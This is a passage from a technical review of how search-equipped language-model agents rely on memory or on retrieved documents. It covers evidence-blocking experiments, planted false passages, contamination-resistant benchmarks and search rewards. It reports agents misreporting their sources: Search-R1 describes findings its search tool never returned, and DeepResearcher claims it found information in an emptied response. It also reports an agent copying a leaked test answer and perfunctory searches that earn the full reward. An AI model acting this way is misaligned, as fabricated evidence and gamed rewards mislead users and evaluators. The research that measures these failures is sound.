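*LiveBrowseComp* applied evidence blocking to six large models on BrowseComp-Plus, a subset of the BrowseComp questions with its own document library. The library labels each question's documents as evidence, gold (high-quality supporting material), irrelevant, or hard negative (seemingly relevant but unhelpful). The team removed all evidence and gold documents from the search index and left the rest. The table gives pass@4 in per cent. The last column is the blocked score divided by the closed-book score.

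| Model | Closed-book | Evidence blocked | Blocked as a share of closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3 | 7.4 | 35% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 40% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 18% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 14% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5 | 2.3 | 9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5 | 7.0 | 31% |
| Mean | 26.1 | 6.2 | 24% |

Every model did worse with a search engine that couldn't help than with no search engine. *LiveBrowseComp* treats this as a sign of "intrinsic knowledge dependence", its term for agents forming hypotheses from memory and using search mainly to confirm them.

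The result fits only part of that description. If memory had decided the answers, the blocked scores would have stayed near 26. They fell by three-quarters, so what the agents retrieved, or failed to retrieve, mattered a great deal. One reason, which *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges, is that hard negatives can lead an agent to abandon a correct answer it already had. Another possibility is that the agent thought of the right name, searched for support, found none and dropped it. In that case the guess came from memory, but the agent rejected it because of the search results. Many trainers would call that sound behaviour, even though it lowers the score here.

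The two conditions also used different instructions. The closed-book prompt invited guesses, but the default search prompt told models to "avoid unsupported speculation", and an agent that ran out of steps or context had to answer from the information it had gathered. (The Kimi models had their own search prompt.) Some of the fall may come from agents that followed these instructions and declined to guess, but the published scores don't separate refusals from wrong answers, so they can't show how much. A simple way to find out would be to give both conditions the same instruction about guessing. Another run with only irrelevant documents, and no hard negatives, would show how much of the fall comes from plausible distractors.

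There is also no score for the same models searching the intact library, so the experiment can't show how much the supporting documents contributed.

### Blocking the evidence on quiz questions

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, ran each question with and without its evidence. They used 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, and the agents searched the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot with BM25, which ranks passages by shared keywords. For the runs without evidence, they deleted all passages from the articles that hold the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage that contained the answer's text. The agents could still search up to eight times. An answer counted as correct if it contained a reference answer. The table gives the percentage correct.

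| Agent | Natural Questions, intact | Natural Questions, blocked | HotpotQA, intact | HotpotQA, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (7B) | 38.5 | 5.1 | 40.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.5 | 4.3 | 28.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.8 | 5.8 | 32.0 | 3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.6 | 14.8 | 54.0 | 9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46.7 | 35.0 | 57.0 | 28.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.1 | 41.6 | 58.3 | 41.3 |

Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the group, kept more than 70% of its score on both question sets when all the evidence was blocked, which is close to how the memory-driven agent behaves. It declined to answer at most 2% of the blocked questions and got about half of them wrong, so a user would have had no warning of which answers lacked support.

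Search-R1 is the only agent in the table known to have trained on search with an exact-match reward, and its results look quite different from the others. It kept about an eighth of its score on Natural Questions and a smaller share on HotpotQA, and it never declined to answer. Across all the agents, 65% of the wrong answers to blocked questions copied words from an irrelevant passage. The small agents mostly relied on whatever text the search tool returned, which neither idealised agent would do.

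These results probably understate how much small models answer from memory. To make sure that blocking hid the answer, Chandradevan and colleagues kept only questions whose answer disappeared from the top 50 search results once they had removed the right articles. Facts that appear in so few passages are likely to be obscure, and a 7-billion-parameter model is least likely to know obscure facts.

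### Agents that follow a planted falsehood

Adding false passages also shows how much the documents influence an agent. *EchoSpec* left the original evidence in the collection and added short passages that stated a plausible wrong answer in varied wording, without supporting evidence. Using questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, it measured the share of previously correct answers that switched to the planted one.

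One planted passage overturned 48% of Search-R1's correct answers, and eight overturned 66%. An agent that answered only from memory would have kept all its correct answers. The 7-billion-parameter model that Search-R1 started from was four to five percentage points less susceptible, so training with an outcome reward seems to have made Search-R1 slightly more likely to rely on retrieved text. Across twelve models, seven of them trained by reinforcement learning, eight planted passages overturned between 58% and 73% of correct answers.

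The planted passages mostly worked by keeping agents from retrieving the original evidence. Search-R1 cut its searches from 2.49 per question to about 1.9, because it tended to stop at the first passage that stated an answer. Three agents (an untrained Qwen2.5-7B and two trained with different rewards) followed eight planted passages in 25% to 34% of cases when they also retrieved the original evidence, and in 70% to 85% when they didn't. Part of that gap may reflect question difficulty, since agents are more likely to find the original evidence on easier questions.

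*EchoSpec* did not split these results by closed-book accuracy, so they don't show how often an agent gave up an answer it knew. They do show that testers should expect failures other than ignoring documents, since an agent that ignores them on familiar questions can still trust them too readily on unfamiliar ones.

### Where queries come from

*LiveBrowseComp* also examined the rollouts on BrowseComp-Plus and traced where each query's key information first appeared. The paper classed a query as model-originated if that information appeared first in the model's own reasoning, and as retrieval-originated if it appeared first in a search result. More than half of every model's queries were model-originated, and the share passed 60% in later rounds.

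This is good evidence that agents search for their own hypotheses, but weak evidence about where their answers come from. BrowseComp questions describe a person or thing only through indirect clues, so any searcher has to propose candidates. A name the agent works out by combining two documents may also count as model-originated, because neither document contains it. The share could rise in later rounds because earlier searches failed and the agent had to think of something new.

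For the second measure, the researchers checked whether agents used supporting evidence once they had found it. The team counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds.

| Model | Supporting evidence used |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 32.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 30.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.7% |

Ignoring evidence this often would be a serious weakness, and the measured rate of document use is low enough that some evidence is surely being ignored. But the rule makes errors in both directions. It counts a document as ignored if the agent returns to it five rounds later, or uses it to rule out a candidate without mentioning it. It counts a document as used if the agent repeats a fact it already knew. Changing the fact in the document and checking whether the answer changes would show which of these had happened.

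### Tool choice and empty results

Ma and colleagues define tool-call hacking by a lack of causal dependence on what the tools return, but most of their detection evidence concerns which tools an agent calls. They measure the entropy of its tool choices,

$$\tilde{H} = -\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log p_i$$

where $K$ is the number of tools and $p_i$ is the share of calls that go to tool $i$. The value is 1 if the agent spreads its calls evenly and 0 if it always uses the same tool. During the training of DeepResearcher, a baseline agent with format and answer rewards, the entropy fell. Their own agent's entropy settled at an intermediate level.

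They also retrained the baseline with an extra tool that looks up facts in a knowledge graph. This agent sent 94.6% of its calls to web search and 3.2% to the browser that opens pages. If the remaining 2.2% went to the knowledge graph tool, the normalized entropy of its tool calls was about 0.22.

The entropy of an agent's tool choices does not show whether its answers are causally independent of the documents it retrieves. An agent that sends every query to web search has an entropy of 0 even if it reads each result carefully, and one that rotates through its tools has an entropy of 1 even if it ignores everything they return. The measure is undefined for Search-R1, which has a single tool, because the formula divides zero by zero. Falling entropy may be a reason to look more closely at an agent, but the agent could also be favoring web search because it is the most useful tool for these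 questions.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the body of a tool's response with the word "content" and left the structure in place. DeepResearcher, a baseline, then wrote in its reasoning that it had found the information and would check something else. Their own agent marked the response as unhelpful and turned to another tool.

The paper reports that this contrast holds across questions and steps, but prints only one reasoning step from each agent and gives no rates or final answers. Its own agent had also practised this kind of test in training, where it was rewarded for changing its verdict when someone tampered with the evidence.

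On blocked questions, Chandradevan and colleagues had the search tool return a message that it had found no reliable results. The share of questions that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined rose on average from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1 searched more but declined fewer than 1%. In 72% of its wrong rollouts, its reasoning described a finding that the search tool had never returned. Since it had no passages to copy from, its answers must have come from its weights, and between 93% and 95% of them were wrong.

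### Starting from a wrong hypothesis

An agent that keeps a wrong answer may never have found the evidence against it, may have found it but not opened it, or may have read it and rejected it. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separate these cases using synthetic worlds, which are small collections of documents about invented people and events. Since the facts exist nowhere else, the agent can't answer from memory.

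In one set of 200 worlds, the agent had to name the author of an invented work. Three documents supported the true author and three supported a rival, but the firsthand records supported the true author. The agent could make eight tool calls, each to run a search or open a document. In one condition, it received only the question. In another, the user also said they believed the rival was the author but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check.

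The wrong suggestion had no detectable effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The table shows the six models it hurt. The first three columns show drops in percentage points compared with the plain question. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the true author.

| Model | Accuracy | Retrieved counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Gave the rival's name after opening it |
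|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 18% |

The two GPT models mostly failed at the search stage. Luna put the suggested name into 79% of its queries, up from 14%, and a keyword search for a name returns documents about that name. Qwen3-Next usually retrieved the counter-evidence but opened it much less often. The last three models opened the counter-evidence and still answered incorrectly, although MiniMax named the rival in 23% of such rollouts even without the suggestion.

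A tester who saw only the final answers would have concluded that all six models ignore evidence. That conclusion fits the last three models best and is less accurate for Luna and Sol, which rarely had the evidence.

A user's suggestion only approximates a wrong memory, and deference to the user may explain some of the lost accuracy. Xiao and Yu also asked agents to state their own hypothesis before searching. This changed accuracy by between −6.0 and +9.5 points, and only the largest gain, GLM-5's, was statistically detectable. But in an invented world, the agent's hypothesis is a blind guess that it has little reason to defend. Neither condition reproduces an agent that confidently misremembers a real fact.

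The experiment also suggests that an agent can open a document without using it. In an exploratory test, Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis. GLM-5's accuracy rose 30.1 points, although it opened counter-evidence almost exactly as often as before. MiniMax opened counter-evidence 7.0 points more often, but its accuracy fell 10.5 points.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) isolates the stages by intervening directly. In one arm, the researchers placed the correct page at the top of the agent's first search results with its ordinary title and preview, so the agent always retrieved the page but still had to choose to open it. The same method would help test whether agents ignore evidence on real questions.

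### Redundant documents

Perturbing one document can miss its influence if another contains the same fact. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents shown at a step and replays the rollout from there, keeping everything the agent had already written. Any systematic difference in what follows is due to the missing document. But if two of the ten documents give Utzon's birthplace, deleting either one changes nothing, so the method assigns no influence to either. It therefore can't distinguish an agent that read them carefully from one that ignored them.

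Editing every document that states the answer avoids the problem but takes more work. Editing only some of them changes the experiment, because the documents then contradict each other and their order can affect which answer the agent gives. Xiao and Yu gave agents a first page of results with one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong one first raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 to 66 percentage points in nine of ten models. A tester should therefore keep each edited passage at its original rank.

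### When memory and the document agree

If the model remembers Copenhagen and the retrieved passage also contains Copenhagen, either would be enough to produce the answer, and there may be no fact about which one did. The tester can only make the two differ and see what the agent answers.

An agent's response to this artificial conflict may not reflect its ordinary behaviour. It could rely on its passages whenever they seem sensible and return to memory only when a passage contradicts an answer it is confident in. The swap test would then record a memory answer, even though the agent normally relies on what it retrieves. The choice of false answer matters for the same reason. An agent might accept "Odense" but reject "Tokyo", so a test with wild substitutions will exaggerate how often an agent ignores its passages. Running the swap with several false answers of varying plausibility would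 show how much the result depends on them.

Questions that the model can't answer from memory avoid a conflict between memory and retrieved documents. They are good for testing whether an agent can read the documents, but they can't show which source it prefers when both provide an answer.

### Reasoning that misreports its source

Reading the agent's reasoning would take less work than rerunning the agent with edited passages. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) defines checks of this kind. One tests whether the reasoning after a search validly summarizes the retrieved text or follows from it. Another tests whether everything gathered during the rollout supports the final answer. These checks catch an agent that contradicts its documents or invents a finding, as Search-R1 did when its search tool returned nothing.

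Checks based on the agent's stated reasoning can't catch a perfunctory search that happens to return the right passage, because the agent can summarise the passage correctly without depending on it. They can also miss a document's influence, because the agent may never mention a document that swayed it. Comparing the final answers before and after editing the retrieved documents is a better test. The agent's account of its reasoning is useful mainly for choosing which step to change next.

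## Using questions that memory cannot answer, for testing and for training

Swapping and deleting documents takes a lot of work, and it is necessary only because the model may already know the answer. When a question can't be answered from memory, a correct answer has to come from the search results or a lucky guess, so ordinary accuracy is a better measure of how well the model uses search. Such questions are also useful in training, because a cursory search on them gets no reward.

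Developers obtain these questions by asking about very recent events, by inventing the facts, or by trying existing questions on the model and discarding those it gets right.

### Recent facts in LiveBrowseComp

LiveBrowseComp is a set of 335 questions that paid annotators wrote in 2026. Each depends on at least one fact from the 90 days before the team built the set. One question asks for the name of a software product with a security flaw. The clues are that its name relates to labour and its developer is a Canadian company whose name includes a word for a nest-building bird. The answer is WorkTime.

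*LiveBrowseComp* started from six databases with dated entries, covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sport and earthquakes. Three filters reduced the entries to candidate events.

- The recency filter drops an event if older information would establish its core facts.
- The obscurity filter drops famous events, because developers keep training models after release and a big news story can reach a model's weights within days. It cut 459,000 news articles to about 1,000.
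- The stability filter drops facts that may still change, such as box-office totals and league standings.

The obscurity filter doesn't always select obscure events. For films it works as described, giving points for few votes and no box-office revenue. But for sport it gives points for finals, championships and crowds above 50,000, and it gives top marks to earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more and to vulnerabilities of critical severity. Questions from those three databases are probably hard to answer from memory mainly because the events are recent.

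Annotators then built a multi-step question around each event. To qualify, they had to solve at least two of the ten BrowseComp questions they trained on. The answer to a new question could not appear in the first three pages of results from searching the question's text. Other people reviewed each question and dropped it if any of three solvers found the answer within 30 minutes. To find questions with more than one valid answer, four models with search tools attempted each question eight times, and reviewers checked whether any alternative answers fitted the clues.

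Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded a question only if every recent page had a substitute. A single recent clue could therefore keep a question in the set. One published example asks for the year of a vulnerability in an email marketing tool, which is 2020. The recent fact is the severity score of a different vulnerability, which helps identify the older vulnerability. An agent that recognised the tool from the other clues could answer without the recent fact.

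Such shortcuts seem to be rare, since every model scored below 2% on the 335 questions without tools. The same models could answer at least a fifth of BrowseComp questions from memory. The table gives percentage scores with search tools, averaged over four attempts.

| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
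| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but in this table it ranges from 13.8 to 35.8, with a mean of 28.6.

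### Why the scores fell

Scores could have dropped because the new questions are harder. To check, the team gave questions from both sets to a separate group of people, who could use only web search and had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions, and took a similar amount of time on each set. These results are good evidence that the two sets are about equally hard for people, although the paper doesn't report how many people or questions were involved.

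Questions that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for agents. Every agent used the same commercial search service, and a page only a few weeks old may be missing from its index or rank low in its results. That would lower every agent's score for a reason unrelated to memory.

MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory as Kimi K2.5, yet their scores with search fell by similar amounts, 32.4 and 30.1 points. If lost memory were the main cause, MiniMax M2.5's score should have fallen much further. But memory can also help in ways that a closed-book test misses, such as by suggesting where to look, so the drop can't be divided neatly between memory and search.

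*LiveBrowseComp* also reports that a model's rank on BrowseComp no longer reliably predicts its rank on the new set, giving a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, against 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart (1 would mean identical rankings). Recalculating from the table above gives 0.77, and nearly all of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which moved from last place to sixth. Without that model the correlation is 0.92, higher than the 0.86 between the English and Chinese sets for the same ten models. For most models, then, BrowseComp predicted rank on the new set well, but it predicted the score itself poorly.

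The set will also become outdated as new models are trained on later text. One of the paper's example events is a short film released in March 2026, which a model trained on text from that summer could have learned about. The team acknowledges that writing replacements by hand is slow and expensive. Testing each new model on the questions without search costs little and would show when models can answer them from memory.

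### Automatic renewal in EvoBrowseComp

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated question writing in *EvoBrowseComp* so that they could replace old questions. The set has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. They count a fact as fresh if it dates from 1 January 2026 or later.

Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, build each question. A writing agent starts from a recently reported person, organisation or event, browses the web for connected facts and drafts a question. It is instructed to make sure that at least half of the facts are fresh and that the answer depends on a fresh one. A filtering agent checks fresh facts against other websites and removes older facts that it considers too well known. A third agent draws the question as a graph, with people and things as points and relations as lines, and looks for a path that reaches the answer while bypassing other clues.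 This is meant to catch surplus clues like those Min and colleagues found in HotpotQA. The agents repeat this cycle at least five times.

The table gives accuracy in per cent on the English questions, averaged over three runs. The BrowseComp scores come from the model developers' own reports, so the set-ups differ.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | BrowseComp, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
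| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9.0 | 46.2 | – |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2.9 | 42.0 | 69.0 |
| GLM-5 | 1.1 | 39.2 | 62.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 31.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 51.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.8 | 16.5 | – |

Wang and colleagues call the questions "contamination-free", which is too strong because Opus 4.8 scores 9% in English and 14% in Chinese without tools. That model may have trained on some text from 2026, or it may have worked out answers from the older facts in the questions. DeepSeek-V3.2, which wrote the questions, does better without tools than its successor. It may share some of the assumptions behind the questions, though nobody has tested this.

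The scores with tools partly measure how few tool calls an agent needs to finish, because each agent could make at most 40. On the English questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its highest reasoning setting ran past the limit 75.5% of the time and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it ran past the limit 38.8% of the time and scored 34.5%.

Human checkers found no fault in 87.8% of a sample of 400 questions. If the rest of the set is similar, about 98 of the 800 questions have a wrong underlying fact, ambiguous wording or a mismatch with their evidence. By comparison, several people checked every LiveBrowseComp question.

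Building the question set automatically took more compute than the paper's introduction suggests. It used about 40,000 hours of GPU time, or 50 hours per question, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason for updating the set only once a year. At each update, they plan to run the strongest available models without tools and remove questions that most of them answer correctly. Questions that only a minority of the models answer correctly would stay in.

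### Invented facts in FictionalHot

Invented facts don't go out of date in the same way, because they won't appear in the news. They can still leak if the benchmark's documents end up in training data, but a developer can then generate new facts.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSeek*, built a set of this kind called FictionalHot. They took a random 10% of the questions in the seven usual test sets and had GPT-5 rewrite each one to be about made-up people and things. Taylor Swift, for example, became Lila Starling. GPT-5 also wrote Wikipedia-style articles about the invented subjects, containing a new answer to each question. Li and colleagues added these articles to the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot, so an agent has to find them among the real ones.

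The table shows exact-match scores for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 3 billion parameters. ReSeek, the team's own agent, judges after each search whether the results were useful.

| Method | Seven original sets, 7B | FictionalHot, 7B | FictionalHot, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no search | 0.181 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| One search, then answer | 0.304 | 0.012 | 0.008 |
| Search-R1 | 0.385 | 0.034 | 0.037 |
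| ReSeek | 0.423 | 0.061 | 0.059 |

The top row shows that the rewriting works, since the models can answer almost no questions about the invented subjects from memory. The other rows are much harder to explain. An article about Lila Starling should be easy to find, because hardly any other page mentions her. But a method that searches once answers 30% of the original questions correctly and only 1% of the rewritten ones.

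Li and colleagues argue that FictionalHot isolates reasoning from stored knowledge, since the small and large models score similarly on it. But two agents that both fail on 94% of questions will score similarly whatever the test measures.

Another of their experiments casts more doubt on the scores. When they connected ReSeek to Google, which has none of the invented articles, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 0.059 instead of 0.061. They describe this as expected, since Google has no information about the fictional subjects. But if the agent had been getting its answers from the invented articles, removing them should have cut the score to almost zero. Some rewritten questions may have kept their original answers, which an agent could still find on the real web. The search tool may also have rarely returned the articles.

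The appendix has two further problems. It lists scores of 0.388 and 0.291 on FictionalHot for two versions of ReSeek trained from base models with PPO, about six times the score of any other version. The decimal points could be misplaced, but the averages in the same table use the scores as printed. The appendix also lists the training data as "hot_benchmark", which resembles the paper's name for FictionalHot combined with the seven older sets, while the main text lists Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Until someone measures how often the search tool returns the invented articles, a score of 0.034 is weak evidence of how well Search-R1 searches.

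### Replaced names in SeedRG

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, make smaller changes to existing questions. Their method, SeedRG, keeps the reasoning a question requires and replaces each name in the question, answer and documents with an invented name of the same type. For example, a question about the nationality of the lead singer of Hurlingham Reggae Band becomes one about the lead singer of Mellow Vibes Harmony, and the answer changes from Italian-Scottish to Galician-Welsh.

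The renamed question then goes through two checks. The first compares the graph of relations before and after the renaming, and rejects the question if the graph's structure has changed. The second asks a model the renamed question three times without documents, and rejects the question if any answer is right. A rejected question gets new names and is checked again.

Liu and colleagues also asked a language model for new questions about unfamiliar subjects. It often wrote about familiar ones, such as the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*. It also invented a band called The Echoes, although a real band has that name. Models answered between 18% and 53% of these questions without documents.

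The table shows accuracy in per cent on HotpotQA questions before and after the names were replaced. "With documents" means the model received the correct supporting documents and did not search.

| Model | No documents, original | No documents, SeedRG | With documents, original | With documents, SeedRG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.0 | 1.4 | 83.8 | 43.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 13.5 | 93.2 | 73.0 |
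| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.1 | 4.1 | 81.1 | 51.4 |

SeedRG removes most of what the models could answer from memory. The abstract gives the reduction as at least 78%, but for Claude it is 71% on these questions and 67% on a second question set.

Accuracy with the correct documents also fell a long way, partly because the models could no longer use memory to make up for poor reading. We can adjust for this by assuming that GPT-5, when given the documents, kept every answer it already knew. On the original questions, the documents then let it answer (83.8 − 50.0)/50.0 = 68% of those it couldn't answer from memory. After the replacement, this fell to (43.2 − 1.4)/98.6 = 42%. The same calculation gives a fall from 87% to 69% for Claude and from 73% to 49% for Gemini. The new questions are therefore probably harder to answer from their own documents, despite the check on structure. One cause might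 be a name that the method replaced in the question but missed somewhere in a document.

The sets are also small. The HotpotQA version has 74 questions, so the 1.4% in the table is one correct answer. Liu and colleagues tested fixed retrieval methods, not agents that choose their own queries, so nobody yet knows how a Search-R1 agent would do on SeedRG questions.

### Filtering the training questions

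Writing the thousands of new questions needed for training takes a lot of work. It is easier to take an existing set and remove the questions the model can already answer from memory.

Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearcher*, trained an agent on live web search, using questions from older sets such as Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Before training, they ran a contamination check to remove questions the model could answer without searching. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems*, the check samples ten answers to each question and drops the question if any answer is correct. The survey also mentions SearchExpert, whose developers kept only questions that need the documents they had collected.

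*HybridResearcher* (2026) uses a similar-looking filter for a different purpose. Its three stages cut 21,000 generated tasks to about 700. The first stage runs the agent on each task and discards those it always or never solves. The agent would learn nothing from these under GRPO, so dropping them makes training more efficient. But questions that the agent guesses correctly half the time are kept, so this stage doesn't stop it from answering from memory.

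The number of samples greatly affects how many questions a closed-book filter removes. If a model answers a question correctly from memory with probability $p$, the question remains after $k$ samples with probability $(1-p)^k$. The table applies this formula to an invented pool of 1,000 training questions.

| Chance of a correct answer from memory | Before filtering | Left after 1 sample | Left after 4 | Left after 10 |
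|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 6 | 0 |
| 20% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 21 |
| 5% | 200 | 190 | 163 | 120 |
| 0% | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 720 | 551 | 441 |
| Closed-book accuracy on what is left | 28% | 12% | 5% | 2% |

Filtering with a single sample removes most of the well-known questions, but answering from memory still earns a reward 12% of the time on those that remain. Ten samples bring this down to 2% but remove more than half the pool. Even then, some of the remaining questions can be answered from memory. If a question has a 20% chance of being answered correctly this way, about two in three groups of five rollouts would contain at least one such answer.

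A lenient judge is a better choice for the filter than exact match, even if the reward uses exact match. An exact-match filter would keep many questions whose answers the untrained model knows but gives in the wrong form. Once training has taught it the right form, the model can earn rewards on those questions from memory.

A filtered set is also specific to one model. This is acceptable in training, but in a benchmark, either each model gets different questions or some models get questions they can answer from memory. Questions about recent or invented facts avoid this problem as long as no model has learned those facts.

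### What filtering removes

A strict filter can remove almost all questions of a certain type. If a model picks at random between two possible answers, the question has one chance in 1,024 of surviving ten samples. Comparison questions such as "Who was born first?" would almost disappear, even when the model doesn't know the answer. A trainer who wants to keep them could apply a separate rule to them, such as dropping a question only if at least nine of ten answers are correct.

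Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions above have a wrong or outdated reference answer that the model never gives. All 50 pass the filter, so they go from 5% of the set to 11%. The Super Bowl question would pass because its reference answer is outdated.

A closed-book filter also lets through questions whose evidence is missing. Among the training questions whose documents Zhao and colleagues found missing, it would remove only those the model can answer from memory, and most of the rest would be impossible to answer. A trainer can add a second test that gives the model the supporting documents and drops any question it still can't answer.

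An agent trained only on questions it can't answer from memory also gets no chance to learn when searching is unnecessary. Developers who want efficient agents therefore include questions it can answer. IKEA's training set mixes the two kinds, as does the one Lin and colleagues used. The mixture isn't enough by itself, since Lin and colleagues' Search-R1 agents still searched almost every time when the reward didn't penalize searches. So removing familiar questions does little harm when the reward depends only on the outcome, and much more when it also penalizes searches.

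Training only on questions that memory cannot answer also removes practice at handling conflicts between memory and retrieved pages. An agent trained this way has had no reason to keep a correct memory when a page is wrong, so it could be easier to mislead on the open web.

There is little direct evidence that filtering makes agents read more carefully. Zheng and colleagues report gains of up to 7.2 points over agents trained on a local collection of documents, but their agent also trained on the live web, so the gain can't be attributed to the filter. Ma and colleagues observed the DeepResearcher agent inventing a finding from an emptied tool response. This is a single example, but it suggests that an agent can still misreport its evidence after training designed around questions it doesn't know. A fair test would be to train two agents on equally large question sets, one filtered and one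 not, and run the swapped-answer test on both.

### Answers that leak through the search tool

Even if a question isn't in the model's memory, the agent can still find the benchmark online. Han, Mankikar and colleagues at Scale AI studied this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). Search-time contamination happens when the search tool returns material derived from the test set, such as a web page with the question and its answer.

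Copying a leaked answer is easy to confuse with answering from memory, because both raise the score without real research, but a copied answer comes from the agent's search results. If a tester changed the answer on the leaked page, the agent's answer would change too, so the swapped-answer test would count this as reliance on documents. A closed-book test would also miss the copying.

Han and colleagues ran three Perplexity search agents on HLE, SimpleQA and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a page from the dataset-sharing site Hugging Face and the page's address contained the benchmark's name. This flagged about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1.0% to 1.2% of SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of GPQA. In one log, an agent compared its own answer with the one in a leaked copy of HLE and adopted the leaked answer.

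On HLE, the agents were more accurate on flagged questions, by over 10 points for one agent and 20 for another. Flagged questions could have been easier, so the team reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy dropped by about 15 points. Because only 3.4% of HLE questions were flagged, this changes the overall score by about half a point, which matters only when two agents are nearly tied.

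The real effect could be larger, because the check misses copies on other sites. When the team limited the search to pages older than each benchmark, scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell. Newer pages had evidently helped, although some may have been legitimate sources. The check could also overstate the effect, because it looks only at the page's address and doesn't confirm that the page shows the answer. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved Hugging Face pages, so the rates apply to one company's products.

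Recent questions can leak too. LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp are both on Hugging Face, where an agent with open web access could find them on the day of release. The standard precautions are weak. Some developers put a marker string in their datasets so that others can exclude them from training data, but Han and colleagues found copies of HLE and GPQA with the marker removed. Restricting downloads fails once someone with access uploads the data again.

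They recommend blocking known sources, searching every retrieved page for the text of the test question, and publishing the filters along with the score. For a benchmark of recent facts, a tester can also hide pages published after the benchmark's release, if the search service dates pages reliably. FictionalHot avoids the problem as long as the agent searches only its local collection.

Training on the live web carries the same risk. An agent that trains on Natural Questions or TriviaQA with a real search engine may find copies of those datasets, and an outcome reward would reinforce copying the answers from them. The closed-book filter in *DeepResearcher* can't prevent this because it tests the model without the search tool. Trainers can reduce the risk by running the same text match on pages retrieved during training and removing any that contain the question.

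## Rewarding the finding and use of evidence

A trainer can filter out questions that an agent could answer from memory, or keep them and reward the agent for searching, for retrieving the right passage or for relying on it. Each of these rewards depends on an automated check, which an agent can often pass without doing the research that the check is meant to detect.

### A reward for searching

The simplest change is to pay for the search call. *R1-Searcher*, which describes the predecessor of the R1-Searcher++ agent, trains in two stages, and the first ignores whether the answer is correct. If $n$ is the number of searches in a rollout,

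$$R_{\text{stage 1}} = 0.5\cdot\mathbb{I}[n \ge 1] + 0.5\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{format correct}]$$

The team used 350 multi-hop questions for the first stage. In the second stage, they dropped the search reward and instead rewarded the model with the F1 score of its answer, minus 2 if the rollout was badly formatted.

The first stage gets the model to use the tool at all. When the team left out this stage, their Llama-3.1-8B agent stopped searching and answered every question directly. This is consistent with the advantage formula, because a group in which no rollout searches provides no evidence that searching works better.

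A perfunctory search earns the full first-stage reward of 1. *R1-Searcher* gives two rollouts on the question of when the last king from Britain's House of Hanover died. A model trained to imitate recorded rollouts assumed from memory that the king was George III, searched for his death date and answered 1820. The agent trained by reinforcement learning first searched for the last king, found William IV, and then searched for his death date, 1837. If both rollouts kept to the format, both would get the full first-stage reward. The no-search penalty in F1+ has the same weakness.

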